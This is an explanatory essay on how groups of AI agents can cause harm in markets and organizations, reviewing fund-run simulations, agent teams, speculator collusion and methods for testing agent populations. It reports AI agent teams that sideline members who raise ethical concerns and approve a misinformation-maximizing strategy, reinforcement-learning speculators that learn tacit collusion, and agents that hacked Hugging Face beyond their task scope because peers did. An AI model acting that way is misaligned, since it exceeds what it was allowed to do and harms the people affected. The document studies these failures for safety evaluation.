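The Q-learning investors did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, investors who stay receive their payoff with probability *θ* and otherwise get nothing. The payoff is set so that staying is worth the same on average as before, so the choice between redeeming and staying should not change. Thirty language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning investors now redeemed in large numbers up to about *θ* = 0.85, although staying at that point paid 1.7 on average if nobody redeemed.

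Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an action after a bad experience and so never discovers that it usually turns out well. The updating rule shows how this can happen. At *θ* = 0.8, staying pays 2 four times in five, so a well-trained program estimates its value at about 1.6. After five defaults in a row, the estimate falls to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the program makes 500,000 attempts, or more than 6,000 at each of the 75 levels of *θ* it distinguishes. Once it has switched to redeeming, it learns about staying only when it tries it at random, which it does less and less often.

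In the 2025 draft, Anand and colleagues also ran a single Q-learning investor in a fund that could default, and it too redeemed far too often, so this behavior doesn't require a crowd even though it looks like a panic. They concluded that the risk of a zero payoff explained the result better than uncertainty about other investors. Testing one agent alone would therefore have revealed the most dramatic failure in the study, provided the tester included default risk.

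### When identical agents disagree

The language-model investors failed differently. They all redeemed when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong. In between, some redeemed and others stayed, although all 30 had the same prompt and the experimenters had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anand and colleagues used a second language model to sort these texts. At *θ* = 0.55, investors that expected the others to choose the best joint outcome stayed. Those that expected the others to play safe redeemed, as did those that thought either choice equally likely. (A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it chose as it did, so this explanation is less certain than the choices themselves.)

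The investors rarely got the arithmetic wrong. At *θ* = 0.55, staying pays more if up to 13 others redeem, and redeeming pays more if 14 or more do. The break-even figure in the investors' reasoning averaged 13.6, close to the correct value of 13.3. They disagreed about how many others would redeem, and the prompt gave them no way to settle it.

The prompt's specification was to maximize the investor's own return. A lone investor met it, but when a group divides, some members must fall short. If 10 redeem, those 10 would have earned more by staying, and if 20 redeem, the other 10 would have earned more by redeeming. This shows that agents who each meet a specification when tested alone can be unable to all meet it in a group, which most other studies do not show. One difference from 1987 is that the failures come from agents with the same instructions acting differently.

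### Teams that lose sight of the rules

Shen and colleagues studied agents that work for the same organization. They gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of the same model, then compared how well the work served the business and how closely it followed the developer's specification. They call the second measure an ethics score. In most of the experiments, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the specification was Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

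Ten of the tasks were consulting assignments that Shen and colleagues took from large enforcement cases brought by ten US federal agencies, so each had an obvious and illegal way to make money. One was to plan how a regional bank could raise its profits and market share, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the group version, the model played managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails and produced a proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its own proposal. A language model then graded the proposals from 1 to 7.

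The other two tasks were software projects, which Shen and colleagues could score by running the finished program. One program recommends news articles to get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories attract more readers. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

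The table gives the average difference between a team and a single agent, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 team | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 team | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (10 tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

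Part of the gap in consulting arose because single agents refused the assignment more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original scale. The standardized effect size without refusals (the gap divided by the typical spread of scores) was 1.59, which is very large. In a task about growing a social media business, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53 and teams averaged 3.41. In a task about selling painkillers, the averages were 5.16 and 3.42, so even the single agent fell some way short of its specification.

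People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also preferred the single agents' work, which averaged 0.72 against 0.38 for the teams' work. The effect size in their ratings was 0.87, half the 1.74 from the language-model grader on the same proposals. The gap is therefore real, but probably smaller than the grader's scores imply.

Transcripts suggested two causes, the first of which was the division of labor. A manager broke the task into parts, and any limit the manager did not write into a part tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or made financial projections did their work without raising any. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but teams nearly always left the safeguards out.

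The second cause was that agents that saw a problem could not stop the others. In the consulting teams, agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then left the senders off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without comment. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work.

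### Why a bad team is not a 1987 crash

Each portfolio insurer could see its whole specification, and the harm reached other investors through the market price. A consulting team's harm is in the proposal it hands over, so a tester can treat the team as one large agent, give it a task and grade the result without asking how many other teams exist.

Size also had different effects in the two cases. More money in portfolio insurance meant more selling after each fall, and the models of 1989 and 1990 suggest that the danger could rise sharply once the amount passed some level. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents and different structures, and the gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on the number of agents or the structure.

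Better members helped some teams. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in consulting and sepsis treatment but stayed the same in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. In 1987, by contrast, a portfolio insurance fund that followed its rule more faithfully would have sold more stock.

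The study is good evidence that a team of agents may break limits that its members respect when working alone. It provides little evidence about what happens when thousands of separate users run the same agent in one market.

### Speculators who profit from a predictable rule

Some of the losses in 1987 involved traders who worked out what the portfolio insurers would have to sell and sold first. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the Wharton School, and their colleagues have studied whether AI speculators could learn to do something similar.

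Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators with private information that learned to trade by reinforcement learning. The speculators colluded, earning more than competition should allow "without agreement, communication, or intent". Goldstein (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In one, a speculator holds back as long as the price looks normal and trades aggressively if the price suggests that a rival has stopped holding back. In the other, which appears when prices are noisy, the speculators give up too early on aggressive strategies after bad results. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the shared mistake increases the speculators' profits.

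In their later work, the speculators can plan. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* outlines a market with three groups: informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited money, and positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators trade heavily in the same direction, the positive-feedback investors follow and push the price further, and the speculators then close their positions together at a profit. Goldstein reports that AI speculators learn to do this, creating bubbles that end in sudden reversals. They can also push prices too low, which is closest to what happened in 1987.

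Portfolio insurers are positive-feedback investors, so speculators can profit by triggering their sales. Suppose speculators sell enough stock to lower the price by 1 percent, at an average of 0.5 percent below the starting price. If the feedback gain is 0.5, the feedback formula gives a total fall of 2 percent once insurers have sold. The speculators then buy back the same amount before the insurers react again. This raises the price from 2 percent below the start to 1 percent below, so they pay an average of 1.5 percent below the start and make 1 percent of the value they traded. Without insurers in the market, they would have bought back at the same average price at which they sold and made nothing.

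The speculators in the model start the price movement themselves, while the traders of October 1987 only had to get ahead of selling that was already coming. This makes the model's speculators more dangerous to anyone who follows a mechanical rule. But they are simulated programs in a simplified market, and nobody has shown that real trading agents behave this way.

Testing an insured fund or a speculator alone would miss the harm. An insured fund tested on past prices meets no speculators who respond to it, and a speculator tested alone has no other speculators to act with. Each speculator also does what it was specified to do, which is to make money. The speculators send no messages, so monitoring their communications would not reveal a conspiracy.

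### Formulas that could not notice each other

The portfolio insurance formulas used in 1987 did not account for the number of other insurers, so they could not reduce sales when others were about to sell. Language-model agents can take other agents into account, and most did in the fund experiment when the outcome depended on it. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes markets steadier.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues report that when the economy was strong, language models never redeemed from the fund, while Q-learning programs did so even when they had no reason to. The language models had an advantage because they could work out that default risk left the average payoff unchanged, whereas the Q-learning programs learned only from their own past results.

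Longer reasoning did not reliably help in the energy experiment. In the scarcest condition, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 45.5 to 10.2 percent when the models reasoned for longer. GPT's went from 39.4 to 46.3 percent and Grok's from 57.6 to 58.1, changes small enough to be chance. The agents knew that three others shared the reserve but could not see what the others were taking.

What agents know about their situation can matter more than how long they reason. In another version of the fund experiment, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy instead of the true figure. This led the language models to reason the same way. At a true *θ* of 0.55, all 30 expected the others to redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, and they adopted the same kind of rule themselves. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed. The shared reasoning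 made the group easier to predict but not harmless, because the theoretical cutoff is about 0.57 and redemptions still waste money when *θ* is above 0.5.

Awareness of others makes things worse when the agents are planning speculators, who do well by anticipating each other and the investors they exploit. Together, the experiments suggest that reasoning about others steadies a group when its members gain from the same calm outcome and have some common basis for expecting it, but that better reasoning gives agents more ways to cause disorder when they gain from it.

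Language models also lack the fixed response that made it possible, in principle, to calculate how much the insurers would sell. When Anand and colleagues removed the financial setting from the prompt and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming, although the payoffs had not changed. When they raised the extra cost of selling the fund's assets from 5 to 35 percent in the 2025 draft, the level of *θ* at which OpenAI's o3-mini stopped redeeming rose by about 0.08, roughly twice the change for GPT-4o-mini. A response slope measured with one model and one prompt may therefore be wrong for another model or prompt.

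In 1987, managers who delayed or ignored their formulas' instructions also limited the selling. An agent that places its own orders removes that delay. It might still hesitate, but the fund experiment gives little reason to expect every copy to hesitate at the same point.

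## What an evaluation would have to measure

Evaluators have three broad ways to deal with harm that no single agent shows. They can widen the specification so that an agent has to consider what would happen if all its copies acted alike. They can test whole populations of agents. Or they can accept that no test of models will establish collective safety, and focus on monitoring systems after release. All three are difficult because they depend on facts that someone testing one agent doesn't have.

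### What if every copy did the same?

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a natural resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. A run lasts 12 months.

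Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the others failed because they did not think through the long-term effects of greed. They therefore told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This is a form of universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units.

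*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with more models. Groups of GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the sentence and all 12 with it. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months either way.

The sentence invited reflection, but it also contained the safe limit, which the experimenters had calculated. An agent in a real market would have to work out the limit itself. To do that in 1987, an insured fund would have needed to know how much other money followed the same rule and how far sales lowered prices.

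Curvo and colleagues also reworded the fishery scenario as a shared house whose residents have to clear out trash, keeping the mathematics the same. Most of the models that had failed in the fishery version succeeded in this one. So an agent that considers everyone's behavior in one setting may not do so in another with the same structure.

Even so, a wider specification has one advantage over any test. An agent that checks what would happen if many agents acted as it does can do so in situations no tester thought of.

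### The cost of holding back alone

The main objection is that restraint by one agent mostly benefits the others. Suppose four of the five fishers each take 20 tons from a full lake. If the fifth does the same, the lake is empty and everyone ends with 20. If the fifth takes only 10, the remaining 10 tons double to 20. If the five then share those equally, the restrained fisher ends with 14 tons and each of the others with 24. An insured fund that refused to sell on 19 October 1987 to protect the market would likewise have borne its own losses in full while slightly improving the price for every other seller.

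Piatti and colleagues tested this by letting four GPT-4o agents settle in for three months, then adding a newcomer told to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average harvest almost halved. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Curvo and colleagues mixed two models in the fishery. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and every run lasted 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted that long. With three, the fishery collapsed in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk.

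One possible remedy is to give a self-interested agent its own reason to hold back. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that knows the other player is nearly a copy of itself can reason that the two will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is likely to bring the better joint result.

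The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of them always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials when the similarity was 80 percent, but fell back to zero at higher levels. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, also responded to scores that were random noise, so anyone could exploit them by inventing a high score.

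Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the theory that Kundu and colleagues developed gives a reason to expect this. Let *b* be the chance that another agent changes its choice in the same way when this one does. With *n* players, the theory guarantees that in equilibrium each player falls short of the best common outcome by no more than

1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹

of the range between the best and worst payoffs. If *b* is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5 percent for two players. For 100 players the limit is over 99 percent, so the guarantee is almost worthless. Thousands of agents would have to be very nearly identical before this reasoning could be relied on to restrain them.

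### Testing the population

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, as their owners will deploy them, over many rounds of interaction, because failures often need time to develop and spread.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing example. Three language models wrote strategies for three simple games, half under instructions to serve the group and half to be selfish. The same models then turned the strategies into code, so hundreds could play without further model calls. The researchers put 9,216 of these strategies into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, varied the share of selfish ones, and ran each mixture 200 times.

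In one game, the players harvest a shared stock that regrows. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in every mixture with four players. With 64 players, even a group with no selfish strategies reached only half the possible welfare. A tester who stopped at four players would have recommended these strategies.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of another user with better results. The table shows where these populations ended up. Welfare is scaled from the worst possible total to the best.

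| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The first game shows most simply why group size matters. The pot is doubled and split equally, so a player who puts in one unit gets back 0.50 from that unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in games of this kind, taking a share without contributing.

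These results also weaken the case for relying on a wider specification. A developer can train its agents to hold back, but users who see selfish agents earning more can change their instructions or switch to a competitor.

Population tests are limited by the population and environment they include. Willis and colleagues used games with two possible actions and strategies that stayed fixed during play. They describe their results as indications of risk, not precise predictions. A test can show that some mixture of agents is dangerous, but a reassuring result covers only the mixtures that the testers tried.

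### Can anyone certify a group?

According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November 2026, "alignment does not compose". If a group of aligned agents needs its own test, then the guarantee for each agent has not carried over to the group. Likewise, a test of the group does not guarantee alignment when the group deals with people, institutions and other groups.

The paper also points to mathematical limits. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a safety requirement, and no finite number of observations can certify behavior over an unlimited range of situations. Rare failures also add up, so an agent that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

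Deployment can also change the conditions that made a test valid. One of the paper's examples is software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers there record more crime, so the software sends even more officers. This loop can keep growing even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. A test on last year's records would miss it, just as tests on past prices missed the effect of portfolio insurance.

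The paper therefore recommends continuous monitoring, simulating how agents compete and cooperate, and assigning clear responsibility to the people who deploy them. It concedes that worst-case mathematical results don't rule out success in restricted settings, and that many applications don't need perfect behavior.

The argument is strongest against certificates that state no conditions. A bridge's weight limit is a condition that people can check. A population test could similarly show that a purchasing agent is safe when up to 600 customers of one supplier use it, provided the supplier keeps a tenth of its capacity spare. Those conditions might change, but someone could monitor them.

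Monitoring alone can detect harm too late. The feedback formula implies that a market can look almost normal until adoption is close to the dangerous level. By the time monitors saw the harm, thousands of customers might already depend on the agent.

### Reporting a slope instead of a pass

Some measurements of a single agent help predict what a group will do. Piatti and colleagues gave each model problems that asked for a sustainable catch, with no other agents present. No model answered correctly more than 30 percent of the time, yet differences in these scores accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. A pass mark of 50 percent would have failed every model and hidden this relationship. The 92 percent figure depends on a few strong models, since most groups collapsed almost at once.

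For a trading agent, the most useful measurement is the response slope. A tester would report how much stock a fund sold after price falls of different sizes, instead of reporting that the fund kept its value above its floor.

A 2011 incident shows how much slopes can reveal. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes two booksellers on Amazon whose software reset their prices once a day. One charged 0.9963 times the other's price, to undercut it slightly. The other charged 1.270589 times the first one's price, perhaps because it didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if it made a sale. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have settled on a reasonable price. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every day, until a biology book cost $23,698,655.93.

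Anyone who knew both numbers could have predicted this, because the price keeps rising whenever their product is greater than one. Testing either program alone could have revealed its number, but not that the other program existed.

An evaluator also needs three things that a slope leaves out: adoption, price impact or its equivalent (such as how much a given number of orders lengthens a queue), and how other agents and people will react.

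Other agents' reactions can also change how an agent itself responds. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes an investigation by the evaluator METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Testing that agent alone could not have measured how much its peers' example influenced it.

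### How many independent deciders are there?

Evaluators also need to know how often copies of an agent make the same choice at the same time. Let *r* be the correlation between two copies' decisions. It is zero if one copy's choice reveals nothing about another's, and one if they always match. The effective number of independent deciders among *n* copies is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives this formula from the variance of the group's average decision. If a single decision has variance *v*, the average of *n* decisions has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent decisions has variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

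| Correlation *r* | 10 copies count as | 100 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of agents can't exceed 1/*r*, however many copies there are. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, the average of a thousand agents' actions varies about as much as the average for two independent agents.

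Suppose each of 1,000 purchasing agents has a 10 percent chance of placing an urgent order on any given day. The supplier receives 100 urgent orders a day on average, however correlated the agents' decisions are. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about 9. If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.5, it is about 212, so the supplier will have many quiet days and some days with several hundred orders. Each agent's own record would look the same in both cases.

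*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that an irrelevant detail can create this kind of correlation. Four agents each decided whether to participate in an activity, without communicating, and the group did best when about a third participated. The prompt also contained a long identification number unrelated to the task. In tests of one agent at a time, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if the number was in the lowest third of its possible range.

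This worked well when each agent had its own random number. When all four shared the same number, about 90 percent of the groups were unanimous, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected from independent choices. The group's loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would have produced, so the four agents were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

Ezaki and colleagues had predicted these failures from the single-agent tests before they tested the agents in groups. But 21 of the study's 89 advance predictions were wrong, and the effect weakened when the number was described as belonging to a record instead of the agent. Testers should therefore measure the correlation between agents' choices using the prompts and data that the agents will use in practice. They also cannot assume that agents from different companies choose independently. On one set of numbers, GPT-6 Sol and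 the Gemini models made the same choice in more than 90 percent of cases.

Communication can raise the correlation further. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of small language models answer questions and then revise their answers. On open-ended math problems, 30 copies that could not see each other's answers were equivalent to about six independent ones, and 30 that debated were equivalent to fewer than two. A trial with no more than five agents was enough to predict the limit for 30.

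The effective number doesn't determine everything a group does. *The Phases of Hierarchy* shows that a majority vote can keep becoming more sensitive as a group grows, even after the effective number has stopped rising. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that a fleet of agents with no common model, prompt or tool still carries a risk of extreme losses if the agents respond to each other, and respond more strongly in bad conditions. Low correlation between agents in separate tests is therefore reassuring only if the agents won't interact once deployed.

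### A population test for purchasing agents

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 clinics buy surgical gloves from one distributor. Each clinic uses 10 boxes a week, and the distributor can ship 11,000 a week. Some clinics use an AI purchasing agent told never to run out and not to overspend. The agent orders enough to cover the distributor's quoted delivery time. When that time gets a week longer, the agent orders 10 extra boxes, which is sensible for one clinic.

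An evaluator needs the same kinds of information here as in the stock market.

| Quantity | Portfolio insurance | Purchasing agents | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response slope | Stock sold for each 1% fall in price | Extra boxes ordered for each extra week of delay | Anyone testing one agent |
| Adoption | Money following the rule | Clinics using the agent | Developers and clinics |
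| Impact | Fall in price for each $1 billion sold | Extra delay for each 1,000 boxes ordered | The distributor |
| Others' reactions | Traders selling ahead of the insurers | Brokers buying ahead of the clinics | Someone running many agents together |

The test starts with one agent. Testers give it the same clinic many times, changing only the quoted delivery time from one week to two, four and eight, and record how much it orders. They repeat this with different wording and model versions, because the agents in the mutual fund experiment responded differently when either changed. Suppose the agent orders 10 more boxes for each extra week of delay.

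Testers next measure how similarly the agents respond to the same event. They give 200 copies of the agent the same news of a factory fire, but different stocks, budgets and patient numbers, and count how many place extra orders on the first day. They do the same for an ordinary week. The correlation on the day of the fire is the one that matters, because agents that seem independent in calm conditions may all react to the news at once.

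Then the testers build the shared market. They keep the number of clinics at 1,000, begin with ordinary buyers who order 10 boxes a week regardless of delays, and replace these buyers with agents a few at a time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar control, keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and changing only how they interact. Kim and Markowitz similarly varied the number of portfolio insurers in their simulated market.

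The testers can predict the result before running the market. An extra 11,000 boxes on order adds one week to the queue, so the feedback gain is 10 times the number of agents, divided by 11,000. The feedback formula then shows how long the delay becomes if a fire initially adds one week.

| Clinics using the agent | Feedback gain | Total added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 week |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.1 weeks |
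| 500 | 0.45 | 1.8 weeks |
| 900 | 0.82 | 5.5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 11 weeks |

The clinics don't use any more gloves than before. The queue is longer only because agents are trying to protect their own clinics from it. Clinics without an agent wait just as long, although they never changed their orders.

This arithmetic assumes that agents react instantly and in proportion to the delay. The simulated market doesn't need either assumption, so any difference between its results and the prediction is informative. If delays are shorter than predicted, for instance, some agents may have recognized that the rush was temporary and waited.

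To find the level of adoption at which harm starts to rise sharply, testers should choose a measure of harm in advance, such as the share of all clinics, including those with no agent, that run out of gloves. They should then raise adoption in smaller steps around the point where that share starts to climb. In the example, going from 100 agents to 500 adds less than a week of delay, while going from 900 to 1,000 adds more than five weeks.

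Two extra checks help explain a bad result. *Draining the Energy Commons* calculates what a planner in control of all the agents could have achieved, which shows whether the shortage was avoidable. Testers can also give one agent a tiny distributor that ships only 11 boxes a week. The feedback gain is again 0.91, but now the agent causes the whole queue. If it notices this and stops, the bad result in the full market probably comes from not knowing what the others are doing. If it keeps ordering here too, it is a poor planner, which a test of one agent is enough to reveal.

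Finally, testers repeat everything with outsiders who adapt. Brokers might learn that a fire makes the agents buy gloves, and stock up first to resell them. The distributor might ration its supplies by filling half of every order, which gives an agent that needs 10 boxes a reason to ask for 20. Doubled orders would double the slope and push the gain above one with only 600 agents. The outsiders need many runs to learn, because a broker who has never seen the agents react can't take advantage of them.

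### Realism, data and responsibility

The simulated market may not resemble the real one. Pierucci and colleagues propose a similar sequence for studying groups of agents, from a hypothesis about how the agents interact to experiments and possible remedies. They add a final step, comparing the results with data from real deployments. They regard validation as the central problem for such simulations, and language models make it harder because their outputs vary and their workings are hard to understand. For the clinics, testers could check whether the simulation reproduces the orders and delays of a past shortage, but people, not AI agents, placed those orders.

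Adoption is harder to measure. A developer may know how many customers use its model without knowing how many use it to buy gloves. A clinic knows which agent it uses but not which ones its neighbors use, and the distributor sees every order but can't tell whether a person or a program placed it. Chiodo and Müller point out that there is no comprehensive register of deployed algorithms, and that developers often don't know what else is operating where their software will run.

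Chiodo and Müller give the example of electricity companies that switch on customers' appliances at night, when demand is low. This works well for one company, but if several calculate the same best moment, a vast number of appliances may start together and destabilize the grid. No company could predict that from its own customer list. Chiodo and Müller propose registers of algorithmic systems, licenses for those who build and deploy them, and requirements for monitoring.

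Even with a complete register, testers would have too many combinations to try. Ten different systems form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, not counting groups of three or different numbers of copies. Testers would have to concentrate on places where many agents share something scarce, such as a supplier, a power grid or a pool of buyers.

It isn't obvious who should run the tests. The developer has the agent but knows little about the market, and has no commercial reason to find out whether its product becomes dangerous when combined with a competitor's. The distributor knows its own capacity but can't run other companies' agents. A regulator could collect information from both, as the Bank of England did when it asked about 50 firms how they would act in the same crisis. But purchasing has no single regulator, and neither do many of the other markets that agents are entering.

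Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. Developers could measure the slope and the agreement between copies without anyone else's data. A regulator or an industry body could combine those figures with data on adoption and capacity, and run the full test only where the estimated gain is high.

### What developers measure now

Developers already test their models extensively, and some tests involve more than one agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities evaluated. Orchestration is about how well agents work together on one job, so it's closer to the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied than to a thousand clinics with no job in common.

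In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares their hacking abilities with those of earlier models and reports that the two have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released. This comparison is important for understanding what one model can do, but it doesn't measure how many copies would respond to the same event.

OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise compares models one at a time. It reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests. An outside commentary, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, says the underlying results appear to be "flags raised over various simulated tasks" and objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from them. A lower rate of violations is still an improvement, but the purchasing agents in the example violate no restriction,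 so they would raise no flags however widely they were adopted.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Many dots could be watching the same news and prices at once. OpenAI could give many copies the same piece of news and publish how strongly they react and how often they agree, without knowing anything about its competitors.

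## Variety, brakes and monitoring for markets with AI agents

A population test may never happen, or it may leave out the mixture of agents that later causes trouble. Regulators and developers could still limit the damage by making agents less alike, slowing or stopping trading in a crisis, and watching what agents do together.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

The case for variety comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations use the same program to make decisions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can make people worse off overall even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

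Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same pool, which includes one outstanding candidate. A screening program picks out that candidate 85 percent of the time, and each firm's own recruiter 80 percent. If both firms use the program, they both miss the candidate 15 percent of the time, because the program makes the same mistake twice. If they use their own recruiters, who make mistakes independently, both firms miss the candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

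Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli cites Ross and colleagues (2026), who found that leading language models trade in similar ways and become more alike as they become more capable. Ross and colleagues estimate that about half the risk from using a single model would remain however many models investors used. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' ratings of market sentiment. Two models can agree because both are right, but Chen and colleagues also found a bias in language models' forecasts, which extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do.

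Central banks have raised the same concern. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), the Bank of England warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. The European Central Bank found that firms could share a risk even if they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

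### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. The market has 20 stocks, cash, and many clients. Each client has an agent that runs on a model from one of a few companies.

The agents form views about which stocks will do well. Part of each view is common to all models, part is specific to the provider, and part is specific to the client. Agents also expect recent returns to continue. An agent updates its plan when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. Each client has a fixed long-term share of savings in stocks, between 30 and 90 percent.

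Many agents also apply an automatic risk rule every day, whatever their views. Half use a volatility target. For a client with 60 percent in stocks, the target is 12 percent a year, and if the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24 percent, the agent sells half the stocks. Three in ten use a drawdown control, which sells half of a client's stocks once the portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak. Like portfolio insurance, both rules protect the client by selling stocks when the market is falling or volatile.

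Kohli calibrated the simulation to real data where such data exist. Stock returns come from 8,312 days of actual prices between 1990 and 2022, in blocks that average 20 days so that crises stay intact. The main version copies the market for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of use. Agents replace about 100 percent of their portfolios each year, compared with 75 percent for real households.

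Other settings are closer to guesses. Nobody knows how much money AI agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1 to 15 percent of the market. Kohli cites evidence that investors use risk rules of this kind, but no evidence on how many AI agents would use them.

The main measure is how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. In those cases, their trades lowered prices by at least 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. An older kind of automated adviser, with the same views but staggered monthly reviews, lowered prices by half to two thirds as much.

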